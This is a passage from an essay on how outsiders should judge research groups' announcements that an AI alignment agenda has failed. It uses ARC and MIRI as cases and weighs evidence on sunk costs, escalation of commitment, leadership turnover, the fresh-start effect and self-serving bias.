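ARC recommended the posts to its own readers. In the comments, one of its researchers called them a good description of the plan and of the common objections to it, but defended a more limited goal. The researcher argued that if ARC could build a formal theory of such explanations and apply it convincingly to neural networks, the theory would probably be useful for something, whether or not the two planned uses worked out. Matolcsi answered that even this goal would require ARC to deal with facts learned from the world. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem. The researcher still thought it best to work out the explanations first, but said ARC should perhaps do some work on both problems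 at once.

Inside knowledge made the argument between the critic and the defender productive, even though they still disagreed. They knew the plan well enough to find a specific point on which one of them could change their mind.

### How the agenda had changed by 2026

ARC soon changed its plan. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) announced a more concrete goal of beating random sampling at predicting what a neural network will do. By June 2026, much of what Winer considered central to the agenda appeared in neither Matolcsi's posts nor ARC's earlier overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). Winer was speaking for himself, not for ARC.

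The new work is organised around a conjecture that for any type of network, some mechanistic method can predict behaviour at least as well as sampling can, on average over random examples of that type. Winer's best evidence was an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output with less computation than sampling. This is a real result of the sort Matolcsi had found lacking, but it applies to networks with random weights, and the structure that makes a network capable or dangerous comes from training. Winer admitted that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and he described continued failure to explain it as a "huge red flag". He could not say how a solution to the diamond problem would work, didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, and reported that ARC had mostly set the problem aside for the time being. Some of his colleagues remained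 optimistic, but his account is close to what Matolcsi had written a year earlier.

In 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC responded directly to Matolcsi's greatest fear. The new plan was to explain everything that happens inside the computation and assume only simple facts about the outside world, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that assumes only simple facts would not assume it. The argument is good, but ARC had not yet tested it, and its author acknowledged that the change made the agenda look much more ambitious. Matolcsi thanked the author but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond, so his inside knowledge had gone out of date in little more than a year.

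Later in 2026 ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, came back to run it. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) described the agenda as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Christiano thought this very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, so that a computer could search for explanations of a network much as training searches for the network. He thought the second less likely than not. He put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. Including smaller benefits, he estimated that the next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. He considered this an exceptionally large effect for such a small organisation.

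Christiano thought that if the agenda failed, there was a significant chance ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC had earlier said only that it would keep to theoretical problems until it became "more pessimistic about tractability" or grew enough to branch out. Outsiders can observe whether ARC explains particular networks, but not how pessimistic it is. In the discussion under his post, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining a set of tiny ones called AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. He still headed ARC in November 2026, and Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, summarised his view that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

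### Deferring when the insiders disagree

People usually defer to a group because its members have seen more than they have. At ARC, that is true of both Christiano and Matolcsi, so it doesn't help an outsider choose between them. If two people have seen roughly the same evidence and one says 10% while the other says zero, most of the difference must come from how they interpret it. An outsider may be nearly as good at interpreting evidence as they are, at least once the two have set out their arguments.

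One could reply that Matolcsi and Christiano did not have the same knowledge. Matolcsi admitted that he never fully understood how Christiano and a senior colleague, Mark Xu, thought about the agenda. For example, people at ARC often said that a method need only know as much as the model does, and Matolcsi wrote in *Low Probability Estimation* that after a year of trying he still couldn't explain what they meant. Christiano may have had a deep insight that was hard to pass on, or the idea may not yet have been clear to anyone. The 2026 reply makes the second explanation more plausible, because it conceded that ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025" on a closely related question. Outsiders should be wary of relying on someone's practical feel for a method when a capable colleague could not pick it up in a year of daily work.

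Former employees are also worth finding, because people who lose confidence at a small organisation are likely to leave, as Matolcsi did. A funder who questioned only ARC's current staff would hear from the people who still believe in the plan and might mistake their agreement for a consensus among everyone who knows it well. ARC made Matolcsi's views easier to find by supporting his posts and sending readers to them.

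The insiders also disagree less than it sounds, since both men thought the ambitious plan would probably fail. Its failure would do little to settle who was right, because failure has a probability of about 90% on Christiano's view and nearly 100% on Matolcsi's, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. They reach different practical conclusions because the stakes are high enough to justify pursuing a 10% chance of success but not a chance near zero. A better test is whether ARC can explain small networks. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that one method that worked on several small networks doing different tasks would greatly surprise him and give him hope, but that success on a single task would change his mind much less. Christiano named a similar milestone. Outsiders can watch for that result without first deciding which of them to trust.

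For now, the safest claims to believe are those that insiders on both sides accept. Matolcsi, Winer and Christiano all describe an extremely ambitious plan that is still far from its goal. A newcomer can rely on that without deferring to anyone, and then decide whether such a long shot is a good use of a career.

### When only the conclusion is public

MIRI's 2020 verdict is at the opposite extreme from DeepMind's, because the research behind it stayed almost entirely private. Outsiders could not count the failed attempts, judge how much they differed, or try the methods themselves. They knew something about the effort, because MIRI had published its budgets and some of its hiring plans, but that kind of information is the least useful for judging the research direction.

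No one outside MIRI knew what its experiments were, so no one in Marks's position could have argued that MIRI had misjudged what they were evidence against. MIRI's staff disagreed among themselves, as ARC's did, but outsiders had no arguments to compare.

A secretive group could still publish a list of the approaches it tried, with the sensitive details removed, or let one or two independent researchers read its notes in confidence and report whether the evidence supports the verdict. A funder is well placed to ask for such a review, perhaps as a condition of the next grant. If the group refuses, outsiders can judge the verdict only by the group's track record and the pressures that might have led it to declare failure too early or too late.

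## Allowing for pressures to carry on

A research group that gives up its agenda may lose the grants tied to it, and some of its staff may lose their jobs. Its leaders have to tell donors and colleagues that their earlier forecasts were wrong. Researchers who spent years learning specialised methods may find that nobody else needs those skills. These are all reasons for a group to wait for stronger evidence against its agenda before stopping. If it does wait, its verdict that the agenda has failed deserves extra weight.

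This argument assumes that the pressures are real and fairly strong. The evidence is better for some of them than for others.

### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked college students to imagine running an airline that was spending $10 million to develop a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, but faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money to finish. Another 60 students read about the same rival, but in their version the company had not started its plane, and an employee proposed building it for $1 million. Only 10 agreed. Both groups were deciding whether to spend the company's last $1 million on a plane with poor prospects, so the money already spent seems to have made the difference.

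A follow-up tested verdicts more directly by asking other students to read the same two stories and estimate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Those whose company had already spent the money averaged 41, and the others averaged 34. Past spending can therefore raise a group's estimate of success as well as make it accept worse odds, and the group may sincerely believe that its agenda is going better than it is. But a seven-point gap looks too small to explain why 85% of one group of students and 17% of the other would pay for the plane. Most of the students who carried on were probably just accepting worse odds.

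Arkes and Blumer also tested people who were spending their own money. They arranged for a university theatre to sell season tickets at a randomly assigned price, either the full $15 or a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

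The sunk-cost effect may not fade in the same way when people are deciding whether to continue a project. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined about 100 results published between 1976 and 2013. In decisions about continuing a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical person who had already invested was keener to continue than about two thirds of those who had not. The effect was larger when a long time had passed between investments, which is a bad sign for research agendas that last for years. Familiarity with economics did not reliably protect people.

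The results varied widely, however, and most came from hypothetical scenarios, often with students. Researchers may also have left studies that found no effect unpublished. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take about 75 such studies to bring the average effect for continuing projects down to 0.2, so they probably do not explain the whole effect. The average is still a poor guide to how much any particular research group will be affected.

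### Responsibility for the original decision

People often assume that the founders of a project will be the last to give up on it. The best-known evidence is a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. Business students played an executive at a struggling company who could give $10 million of extra research money to one of two divisions. Some then learned that their chosen division had done badly over the next five years, and others that it had done well. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students put 64.8% of the new money into their original choice after bad results but only 46.0% after good ones. The tendency was weaker among students who had not made the first decision.

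Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Armstrong and colleagues adapted Staw's materials to decisions about advertising and product design, and ran seven comparisons. In five, people put slightly less into their original choice after bad results than after good ones. In the other two they put in more after bad results, but the difference was not statistically significant. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, who invested more in whichever division had done well. Whether they had chosen the division themselves made no detectable difference. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, found partial support for Staw, but failed to reproduce a 2007 result in which responsibility and the possibility of regret made people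 commit more. FORRT's online record of replications lists one mixed result and one failure in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

The Polish result may be due to a missing step. Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first choice briefly in writing, but Białek and colleagues did not. Researchers who start an alignment agenda usually do justify it, often at length and in public, so this step may be the part of the experiment that most resembles their situation. But Armstrong and colleagues kept a written explanation in their first experiment and still found no effect, so the missing step is not a very convincing reason for the Polish result.

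Staw's original result is also hard to interpret as a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to work out which division would repay the money, and that investing in either was defensible. The same is true of many research agendas, where a slow start may mean the idea is bad or it needs more time. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* adds that almost no experiments have tested personal responsibility with real consequences for the people deciding.

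Arkes and Blumer's results on this point are equally unclear. Fewer students wanted to finish the plane when the story was about somebody else's company (37 of 58) than when the story made them the company's president. But in a choice between two ski trips, it made no difference whether students had paid for the trips or won them.

MIRI's verdict came from Soares and Yudkowsky, who had led the research since it began in 2017. The evidence supports giving their verdict only a little extra weight because they were rejecting their own plan. The case that people hold on to projects because of past investment is considerably stronger than the case that they do so because they made the original decision.

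### Organisations with only one project

Jobs and grants may matter more than psychology. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared how large, established drug companies with many products and young companies decide which candidates to keep, using 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. The young companies had not yet brought a drug to market and often had only one serious candidate.

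The young companies were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, to the second, which looks for signs that the drug works. But their results in the second phase were less promising, and fewer of their drugs went on to the third phase or won approval. If the young companies had simply had worse drugs, one would expect them to drop more after the first phase. Since they dropped fewer, Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to abandon their company's only project. The pattern was stronger among young companies with a lot of cash, because managers need money to continue a weak project.

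Unlike the classroom experiments, this evidence comes from real decisions with careers and large sums at stake. But the companies had shareholders, and their managers had a chance of large profits if a doubtful drug succeeded. Alignment researchers have no similar chance of profit, but they do have salaries and often believe strongly that their work matters.

The comparison with drug companies helps identify which alignment groups are likely to stop late. Google DeepMind's interpretability team could give up sparse autoencoders and go on studying neural networks for the same employer, much as a large drug company can move its staff to another product. Its negative verdict on sparse autoencoders probably hurt the team's pride and made some of its specialised skills less useful, but didn't threaten its jobs. ARC is closer to a young company with one drug, because it is a small nonprofit built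 around one very ambitious plan. An announcement from ARC that the plan had failed would therefore be stronger evidence than a similar one from a team with other work to turn to. For the same reason, ARC's continued work is weak evidence that the plan is working. MIRI in 2020 was somewhere in between, because the 2017 research was its largest programme, but it had others and its leaders were free to look for new ones.

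### Admissions against interest

Courts in many countries give special treatment to statements that damage the person who made them, on the theory that people seldom say such things unless they are true. Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, modeled a similar idea mathematically. In his model, a political leader choosing between options relies on an adviser who knows more about them but gives only a simple recommendation. The adviser's bias affects how bad an option must be before they recommend against it. Calvert showed that a leader may do better with an adviser who shares the leader's bias than with a neutral one.

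For example, suppose a research agenda has a quality score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A researcher already working on it would leave only if the expected score fell below 20. A neutral adviser, who knows the true score, recommends stopping whenever it is below 50. If this adviser says "stop", the expected score falls to 25, so the researcher stays. They would also stay if told to continue, so the advice is useless to them. An adviser who is loyal to the agenda recommends stopping only when the score is below 20. If this adviser says "stop", the expected score falls to 10, and the researcher leaves.

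The loyal adviser's encouragement is much weaker evidence. "Continue" raises the expected score from 50 to 75 when the neutral adviser says it, but only to 60 when the loyal one does. Outsiders should therefore give little weight to reports that things are going well from a group with strong reasons to carry on. An adviser can also be too loyal to be useful. One who would say "stop" only when the score was below 1 would hardly ever say it, and the researcher could waste years waiting for a warning.

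This adjustment depends on knowing which way the adviser leans. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be the loyal one or a restless one who recommends stopping whenever the score is below 80. The restless adviser says "stop" four times as often, so most warnings come from that type, and the expected score after a warning is 34. Such a warning is weaker evidence of a bad agenda than the neutral adviser's. If a group was eager to leave, an outsider who gives its verdict extra weight because it "must have wanted to continue" will make the error larger.

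The pressure to carry on also has to be strong enough to matter for the people who made the decision. Leaders may not depend on an agenda even when their organisation does. A well-known director can often raise money for something new, whereas a junior researcher with a narrow speciality may have to find another employer. When MIRI changed direction, some staff left because the new work did not suit their skills. Their jobs were more at risk than those of the two people whose loss of hope defined the failure. If staff with that much to lose publicly agree that an agenda has failed, their agreement may be more informative than the leaders' statement.

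### Whether candour pays

Researchers can admit failure more easily if their audience rewards it. Alignment researchers publish much of their work on forums where readers value people who change their minds, so a frank account of failure can improve a researcher's reputation there. When DeepMind published its results on sparse autoencoders, for example, critics such as Marks questioned what the experiments had shown but treated the team as colleagues with useful evidence. ARC even sent its own readers to Matolcsi's criticisms of its agenda. Both cases suggest that the community respects people who admit doubt.

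Public admissions of failure are also a biased sample, since they come only from people who spoke up. A researcher who expected to lose a job or a grant by admitting failure may have said nothing, and nobody would know. A fair test would compare the later funding and careers of groups that announced a failure with those of similar groups that failed quietly. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how large the reward for admitting failure is or whether it outweighs the harm.

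Funders' reactions are harder to judge than forum readers'. In the post that reported its failure, MIRI also announced a new award of $563,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, for its research "going forward". A failed programme evidently did not put every funder off. But the fund decided on the award before MIRI announced the failure publicly, so it cannot have been rewarding the announcement, and MIRI did not say how much the fund knew about the programme's problems. The would-be donor who was still asking about MIRI's past failures in 2025 shows that an admission can remain awkward for years.

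Outsiders can look at what kind of admission a group makes. A group risks more by describing its own mistakes in enough detail for a rival to use them than by saying that an ambitious project did not work out, especially if everyone can already see that the project produced nothing. Coordinal's founder admitted that a friend could not work out how to use the product, and so risked more than a founder who blamed the market would have done. Soares's statement falls between these two kinds of admission. He conceded that his team's own failures might be to blame, but MIRI's secrecy meant that readers never learned what those failures were.

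Rewarding candour weakens the argument that an admission of failure is credible because it goes against the researchers' interests, though it doesn't necessarily defeat it. Praise on a forum is unlikely to make up for losing a salary. But a secure team that can move straight on to other work loses little by admitting failure, and praise may be enough to make up for that. An outsider should then treat the team's verdict like one from a neutral adviser.

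### MIRI's money in 2020

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its estimate of $6.8 million, mostly because it had moved staff and taken other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. It listed $4.38 million in support from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors, which adds up to roughly $6.4 million. If the fund's figure did not already include the new award of $563,000, the total was closer to $6.9 million. Both totals are below what MIRI expected to spend. It expected to need between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021.

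MIRI said it was skipping its winter fundraiser partly because its research was in transition. It still welcomed donations, and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

MIRI told its donors that its main programme had failed and then chose not to run a winter fundraiser, in a year when it was spending more than the listed support. One could take this as proof that money did not influence the verdict, since an organisation desperate for cash would hardly act that way.

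The same facts also suggest that admitting failure carried little financial risk. MIRI's two-year grant from Open Philanthropy was far from over, so it would not need to persuade its biggest funder again for some time, and it hoped to have something new to offer by then. Its funding also did not clearly depend on the 2017 research, since Open Philanthropy had backed MIRI in 2016 without being convinced by its research plan. The fundraiser MIRI didn't hold might not have raised much anyway, because it would have had no research plan behind it.

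MIRI's account contains an ordinary explanation for the timing. During the pandemic, many of the researchers lived and worked together in rural areas, which MIRI said led to faster feedback and more changes of direction. It called the move away from the 2017 research the biggest of these changes. Nothing in the account suggests that MIRI waited until the grant was safe, as a reader might suspect.

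Both readings can be partly right. Secure funding made it easier for MIRI to be honest, which is a reason to trust that Soares meant what he wrote. But a statement deserves extra weight for going against the speaker's interest only if the speaker loses something by making it, and this one seems to have cost MIRI little money in the short term. On finances alone, MIRI looks more like Calvert's neutral adviser than his loyal one.

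Among the young drug companies, though, those with plenty of cash were the most inclined to keep weak projects alive, so MIRI's comfortable position could have made it easier to carry on. MIRI nevertheless stopped after about three years, which counts a little in the verdict's favour. It would count for more if the 2017 research had been the only thing MIRI could do.

### Failures that nobody announces

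The pressures that make groups stop late can also make them stop without saying so. Drug trials again provide some of the best figures, because US law requires companies to register many trials before they know the results. In 2017 a new US rule broadened the duty to report results and clarified what companies had to report. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues measured how often companies reported results from phase 2 trials within two years of the trials finishing.

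| Outcome of trial | Reported within two years, before the rule | Reported within two years, after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful | 60% | 75% |
| All | 68% | 78% |

"Unsuccessful" here includes inconclusive trials and trials that ended early. Before the rule, companies were much more likely to report a success than a failure. Afterwards the gap narrowed but did not close. Many of the additional reports of failure appeared just after the one-year deadline, when penalties began to apply, so the penalties apparently prompted companies to report. The share of trials reported within two years rose even more for organisations outside the industry, from about 20% to about 60%.

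These figures also let outsiders estimate how many unreported trials failed. Suppose 30 of every 100 trials succeed. At the old reporting rates, about 26 successes and 42 failures would be reported within two years. Of the other 32 trials, about 28 would be failures. An outsider would therefore overestimate the success rate by counting only the reported trials, and would be wrong nearly nine times out of ten if they assumed that an unreported trial had gone well.

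Alignment research has no register of this kind and no deadline. A quiet group may have failed, but it may also be busy, secretive or short of people who like writing. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence of failure than a completed trial with no published results, and it is not much evidence of success either. If one group announces that its approach has failed while five groups with similar approaches say nothing, an outsider should not count this as five to one in favour. It would be better to ask the five what they had hoped to achieve by now, and whether the people who started the work are still doing it.

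Funders could reduce the problem by requiring a report on a fixed date whatever the result, so that a missing report would itself be informative. The drug figures suggest that such a requirement could also delay new work. After the rule took effect, the share of first-phase trials followed by another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues think that companies were waiting to learn from one another's results, although they acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes. Alignment groups have less reason than drug companies to hide a failure from rivals, but they might be just as tempted to let someone else try a doubtful idea first.

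## Allowing for pressures to stop

Some groups give up too early. Low initial hopes, new leaders and the wish for a fresh start can lead a group to announce failure sooner, which makes the announcement weaker evidence. A group that has fallen short may also find it more comfortable to say the problem is too hard, which distorts its explanation even if it was right to stop.

### Low expectations from the start

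Suppose two groups work on the same agenda, and each will stop when it puts the chance of success at 5%. The first starts at 50%, so its odds must fall from 1:1 to 1:19, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 against the agenda. The second starts at 10%, or 1:9, and needs a ratio of only about 2, which one disappointing year could provide. Even if both groups announce that they are stopping in the same words, the first would have seen much stronger evidence against the agenda.

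But pessimists do not always quit early. A group that takes up an agenda with a 10% chance of success evidently thinks that chance is worth pursuing, and it may carry on until its estimate falls to 1%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 against success. Christiano came back to lead ARC while giving its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance. A group's reputation for pessimism is a poor guide to how far its estimate had to fall before it stopped, which is what matters.

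This pressure follows from arithmetic, so an outsider can accept that it exists without a psychology experiment, but needs the group's old forecasts to detect it. If the group wrote before it began that success was unlikely, and its verdict is only slightly more pessimistic, the group learned little from the work. An outsider can also check how far the pessimism extends. Failed experiments should lower a group's hopes for its own agenda and for similar ones. If the group is just as pessimistic about approaches it has never tried, most of its pessimism probably came from something other than the experiments.

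### New leaders

Barry Staw, whose 1976 experiment on responsibility later researchers struggled to reproduce, also looked for the effect in real banks. When a borrower is in trouble, a bank can set aside money for the expected loss (a provision) and eventually write the loan off. In both cases the bank admits that a loan went wrong, which resembles a research group's verdict on its own agenda. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions and write-offs, but neither predicted turnover.

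This fits the idea that people find it easier to admit a loan has gone bad if someone else made it. But executives seldom leave at random. A board may learn of trouble before it shows in the accounts, replace the executive and ask the successor to clean up.

India's government-owned banks offer a better test, because their chief executives must retire at 60 however the bank is doing. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) studied 79 changes of chief executive under this rule, comparing each bank with other government banks that kept their chief executive in the same quarter. In a new chief executive's first quarter, the ratio of provisions to income rose by 8.5%. Lending fell by 7% over the year of the change. Nothing similar happened in a departing chief executive's last year.

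The researchers considered three motives. New chief executives might exaggerate losses to make their later profits look better, a trick known as a "big bath". They might be revealing losses that their predecessors had hidden. Or they might be protecting themselves against loans they had not made and could not easily assess. The extra provisions mostly reflected information about loans that later went bad, which counts against exaggeration. But the banks' shares fell by 1.7% over the three days around the new chief executives' results, whereas earlier studies had found that investors welcome honesty about bad loans. The fall in lending also did not come from cutting off borrowers whom the old chief executives had propped up. Sarkar and colleagues therefore favoured self-protection. Their argument from share prices is weaker than the rest, because shares can also fall when honest news is worse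 than investors expected.

On this account, new chief executives are cautious because they know less than their predecessors. Government-owned companies outside banking, where a newcomer can more easily see what they have inherited, showed no such change. This is a problem for anyone who defers to a research group because of its inside knowledge, since a director who arrives from elsewhere and closes the main programme within months may not have had time to gain that knowledge.

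A more innocent possibility is that new leaders correct a delay. *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis* (Tantri, 2024) studied Indian government banks during the global financial crisis, when the central bank let them ease the terms of troubled loans without recording a loss. Of the 27 banks, 11 changed chief executive during the crisis because of the retirement rule. Banks with new chief executives were about 29% less likely to lend more to firms whose profits had not covered their interest payments even before the crisis, and about 30% less likely to ease the terms of those firms' existing loans.

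Years later, the central bank sent in auditors. The gap between the losses the auditors expected and the losses the banks had provided for was larger at banks that had kept their old chief executive through the crisis. Firms that had borrowed from banks with new chief executives also increased their investment more than firms that had borrowed from banks with old ones. The old chief executives do seem to have been hiding bad loans, and the new ones were right to be stricter.

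Tantri found no significant difference of this kind in ordinary times, or at banks that were short of capital, where admitting the losses could have threatened the bank. New leaders are therefore most likely to be correcting a delay when the old leaders had reason to play down a recent event and the organisation can survive the admission. In AI research, a sudden advance that undermines an agenda's assumptions might be such an event. If little has changed except the director, an outsider has more reason to suspect the new director's caution.

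The effects are also modest. An 8.5% rise in provisions suggests that new leaders are somewhat quicker to admit losses, not that a change of leaders would make a healthy programme look hopeless.

An outsider can first check the dates, since turnover can explain a verdict only if the new leaders arrived before the group reached it. An outsider can also ask the people who began the work whether they agree with the verdict. If they do, the change of leaders hardly matters.

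### The appeal of a fresh start

Researchers tired of a struggling agenda may want to start again on something their past mistakes have not affected. *The Fresh Start Effect* (Dai, Milkman and Riis, 2014) describes a related pattern in everyday life. It argues that dates such as New Year's Day or a birthday divide life into periods. People can then leave their failures in an earlier period and take a broader view of their lives, which makes them keener to pursue their goals.

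The researchers tested this with three sets of records. American Google searches for "diet" over eight and a half years were 82% higher at the start of a year and 14% higher at the start of a week. Searches for "news", "weather", "laundry" and "gardening" did not follow the same pattern. At a university gym with 11,912 student members, the chance of a visit rose by 33% at the start of a week and 47% at the start of a semester. Students also went more often after a birthday, except the 21st, after which they went less. The third set was 66,062 contracts from a website where people commit to a goal and can agree to lose money if they miss it. People signed more of these at the start of a week, month or year.

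These findings all concern individuals taking up goals that almost everybody approves of, not groups dropping projects. The tendency to start diets on Mondays may not extend to abandoning research agendas in January. Dai and colleagues also acknowledged that they could learn little from their records about why the effect occurs.

A later paper, *Anticipated temporal landmarks undermine motivation for continued goal pursuit* (Koo, Dai and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to the case of a research group. It used an archival study and four experiments to examine people who were already working towards a goal. Those who expected a new beginning made less effort before it, because they trusted their future selves to do the work, and they did not necessarily make up for it afterwards. A research group that expects a new grant or strategy might likewise put less effort into its current work, then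 treat the poor results as evidence against the agenda. But reducing effort is very different from quitting, and a group has colleagues and funders who may notice.

Dai and Li (2019) reviewed this research in *How experiencing and anticipating temporal landmarks influence motivation* and described several complications. A new beginning encourages people who have been doing badly but may discourage those who have been doing well. People approaching a new decade of age make more major life changes, including good ones such as running a marathon and bad ones such as having an affair. People who plan to start on a special date also tend to underestimate how hard their goal will be. That mistake seems the most likely to affect a research group, because it knows the difficulties of its old agenda in detail but has not yet encountered those of the new one.

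Changing direction also has a downside. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, found that the further scientists and inventors moved from their past work, the less impact their new work had. A reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, praised the study's data but thought it had not explored the benefits of changing direction enough (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also raised other possible explanations for the finding, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer to publish.

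If the penalty is real, a group that understands it and leaves anyway must think poorly of its old agenda, so outsiders should give its verdict more weight. But a group excited about a new idea may not have considered the penalty. An outsider can compare how the group describes the two agendas. If it lists specific obstacles for the old agenda but only hopes for the new one, or if it chose the new one before the results came in, the group may have reached its verdict sooner because it wanted a fresh start.

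### Blaming the problem

A research group that has failed can blame the difficulty of the problem or its own shortcomings. Blaming the problem is less embarrassing and probably does less harm to the group's next grant application.

People tend to credit themselves when things go well and blame circumstances when they go badly, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Mezulis, Abramson, Hyde and Hankin combined 266 studies of it in 2004. Coalson reports in an honours thesis that the average effect was 0.96 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.02. This means the typical explanation of a success is more flattering to the person than about five out of six explanations of a failure. The average effect is about twice the one Roth and colleagues found for sunk costs in decisions about continuing a project, though the two measure different things.

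Learning about the bias doesn't seem to remove it. Coalson also describes a 1996 experiment in which people who had just been told about self-serving bias rated themselves less prone to it than the average person. Teams have the bias too. Athletes, for instance, tend to credit their team for its wins and blame its losses on something else.

Pride may not be the only reason people blame failure on outside causes. People usually expect their efforts to work, so they may look for such causes simply because failure surprised them. The early evidence was also much stronger for taking credit than for dodging blame, which is the bias that matters in a verdict on failed research. Outsiders also can't tell from an average bias whether a particular excuse is false, since some problems really are too hard.

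Still, the bias gives outsiders a reason to be more sceptical of "the problem is intractable" than of "our execution was poor". They can look for mistakes that the group says it could have avoided, such as those Coordinal's founder described. They can also check whether the group explains its successes in the same way as its failures. A group that credits good results to its own talent but blames bad ones on the state of the field deserves less trust on both.

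### MIRI's turn to policy in 2024

In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority for MIRI than research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt the training of larger AI models, or at least the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* had been the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Bourgon had attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader asked each guest how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

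Only MIRI's loss of hope in a technical solution bears on alignment research. A group could also shift from research to policy because policy had become more promising, without having learned anything bad about its research.

A change of leaders cannot explain the 2020 verdict, because the people who reached it had led the work from the start. Bourgon became chief executive almost three years later, in the autumn of 2023. Turnover explains little of the 2024 priorities either. In a funding update late that year, MIRI said that it began cutting alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to communications and governance in 2023. By March 2023, before Bourgon took over, Yudkowsky had given a widely heard interview and published the *Time* article. According to Bourgon's update, Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level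 of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter, so they were hardly defending the old approach against a new chief executive.

The wish for a fresh start is also a poor explanation of the 2020 verdict, because MIRI was still searching for a new plan and took more than two years to settle on one. By 2024 it had a new project, but Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. The new direction was also a financial risk. MIRI did not know how many of the funders who had supported its research in 2019 would pay for policy work, though it thought the simpler message might be easier to fund. It had time to find out, since it expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years.

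MIRI's documents show a faint self-serving bias. The late 2024 update describes alignment research as having gone far too slowly "both at MIRI and in the larger field", which spreads the blame, while Bourgon's update counts "the moderate success of our communications efforts" among the reasons for new hope. But Bourgon's update claims less than a self-flattering organisation would, since it also credits the release of ChatGPT and calls public statements by the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio apparently pivotal.

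MIRI's general pessimism is the pressure that best fits the 2024 update. The 2020 verdict was about MIRI's own programme, which its leaders knew better than anybody. The 2024 update extends the pessimism to the whole field, including approaches MIRI had never pursued and had little private information about. MIRI can't have learned much from secret experiments with new foundations for AI about how well other people's methods work on ordinary neural networks.

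Expectations about when artificial general intelligence will arrive add to the pessimism, as they did in 2020. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast was nine years, although one person said 52.

However, MIRI has not always been pessimistic. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. As late as 2018, Soares was confident about the new research. MIRI's pessimism about its own programme was therefore partly a response to events. It is harder to say how much those events should have changed its view of everyone else's work, and several people have argued that MIRI became too pessimistic about that work.

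### The dispute over MIRI's pessimism

In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote an angry reply to a published discussion in which Yudkowsky had been gloomy about most of the field's work. They disagreed about "prosaic" alignment, the attempt to make AI safe while building it with today's machine-learning methods. Shimi said that apart from Yudkowsky and a core group at MIRI, every researcher he knew, including someone else at MIRI, thought it was possible, though perhaps very hard. He thought nobody had given a good argument that it was impossible, and that people gave MIRI's view extra weight because MIRI had founded the field. He also accused MIRI's leaders of pursuing the theory they enjoyed and, when it made no progress, declaring everyone else's work worthless instead of trying something different.

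The accusation is, in effect, that MIRI's leaders explained their failure in a self-protecting way. If they had failed at their own approach, it would have been comforting for them to think that no other approach could work either.

Several people replied that, as they read him, Yudkowsky thought people would fail to manage prosaic alignment in time, not that it was impossible. That is a judgment about human institutions as well as the technical problem. One of them suggested that the two sides were addressing different problems, as if Yudkowsky wanted a cure for ageing and others kept offering him treatments for cancer. This person also warned Shimi against relying on the majority view among alignment researchers, who are a biased sample because people seldom choose to work on a method they think is hopeless.

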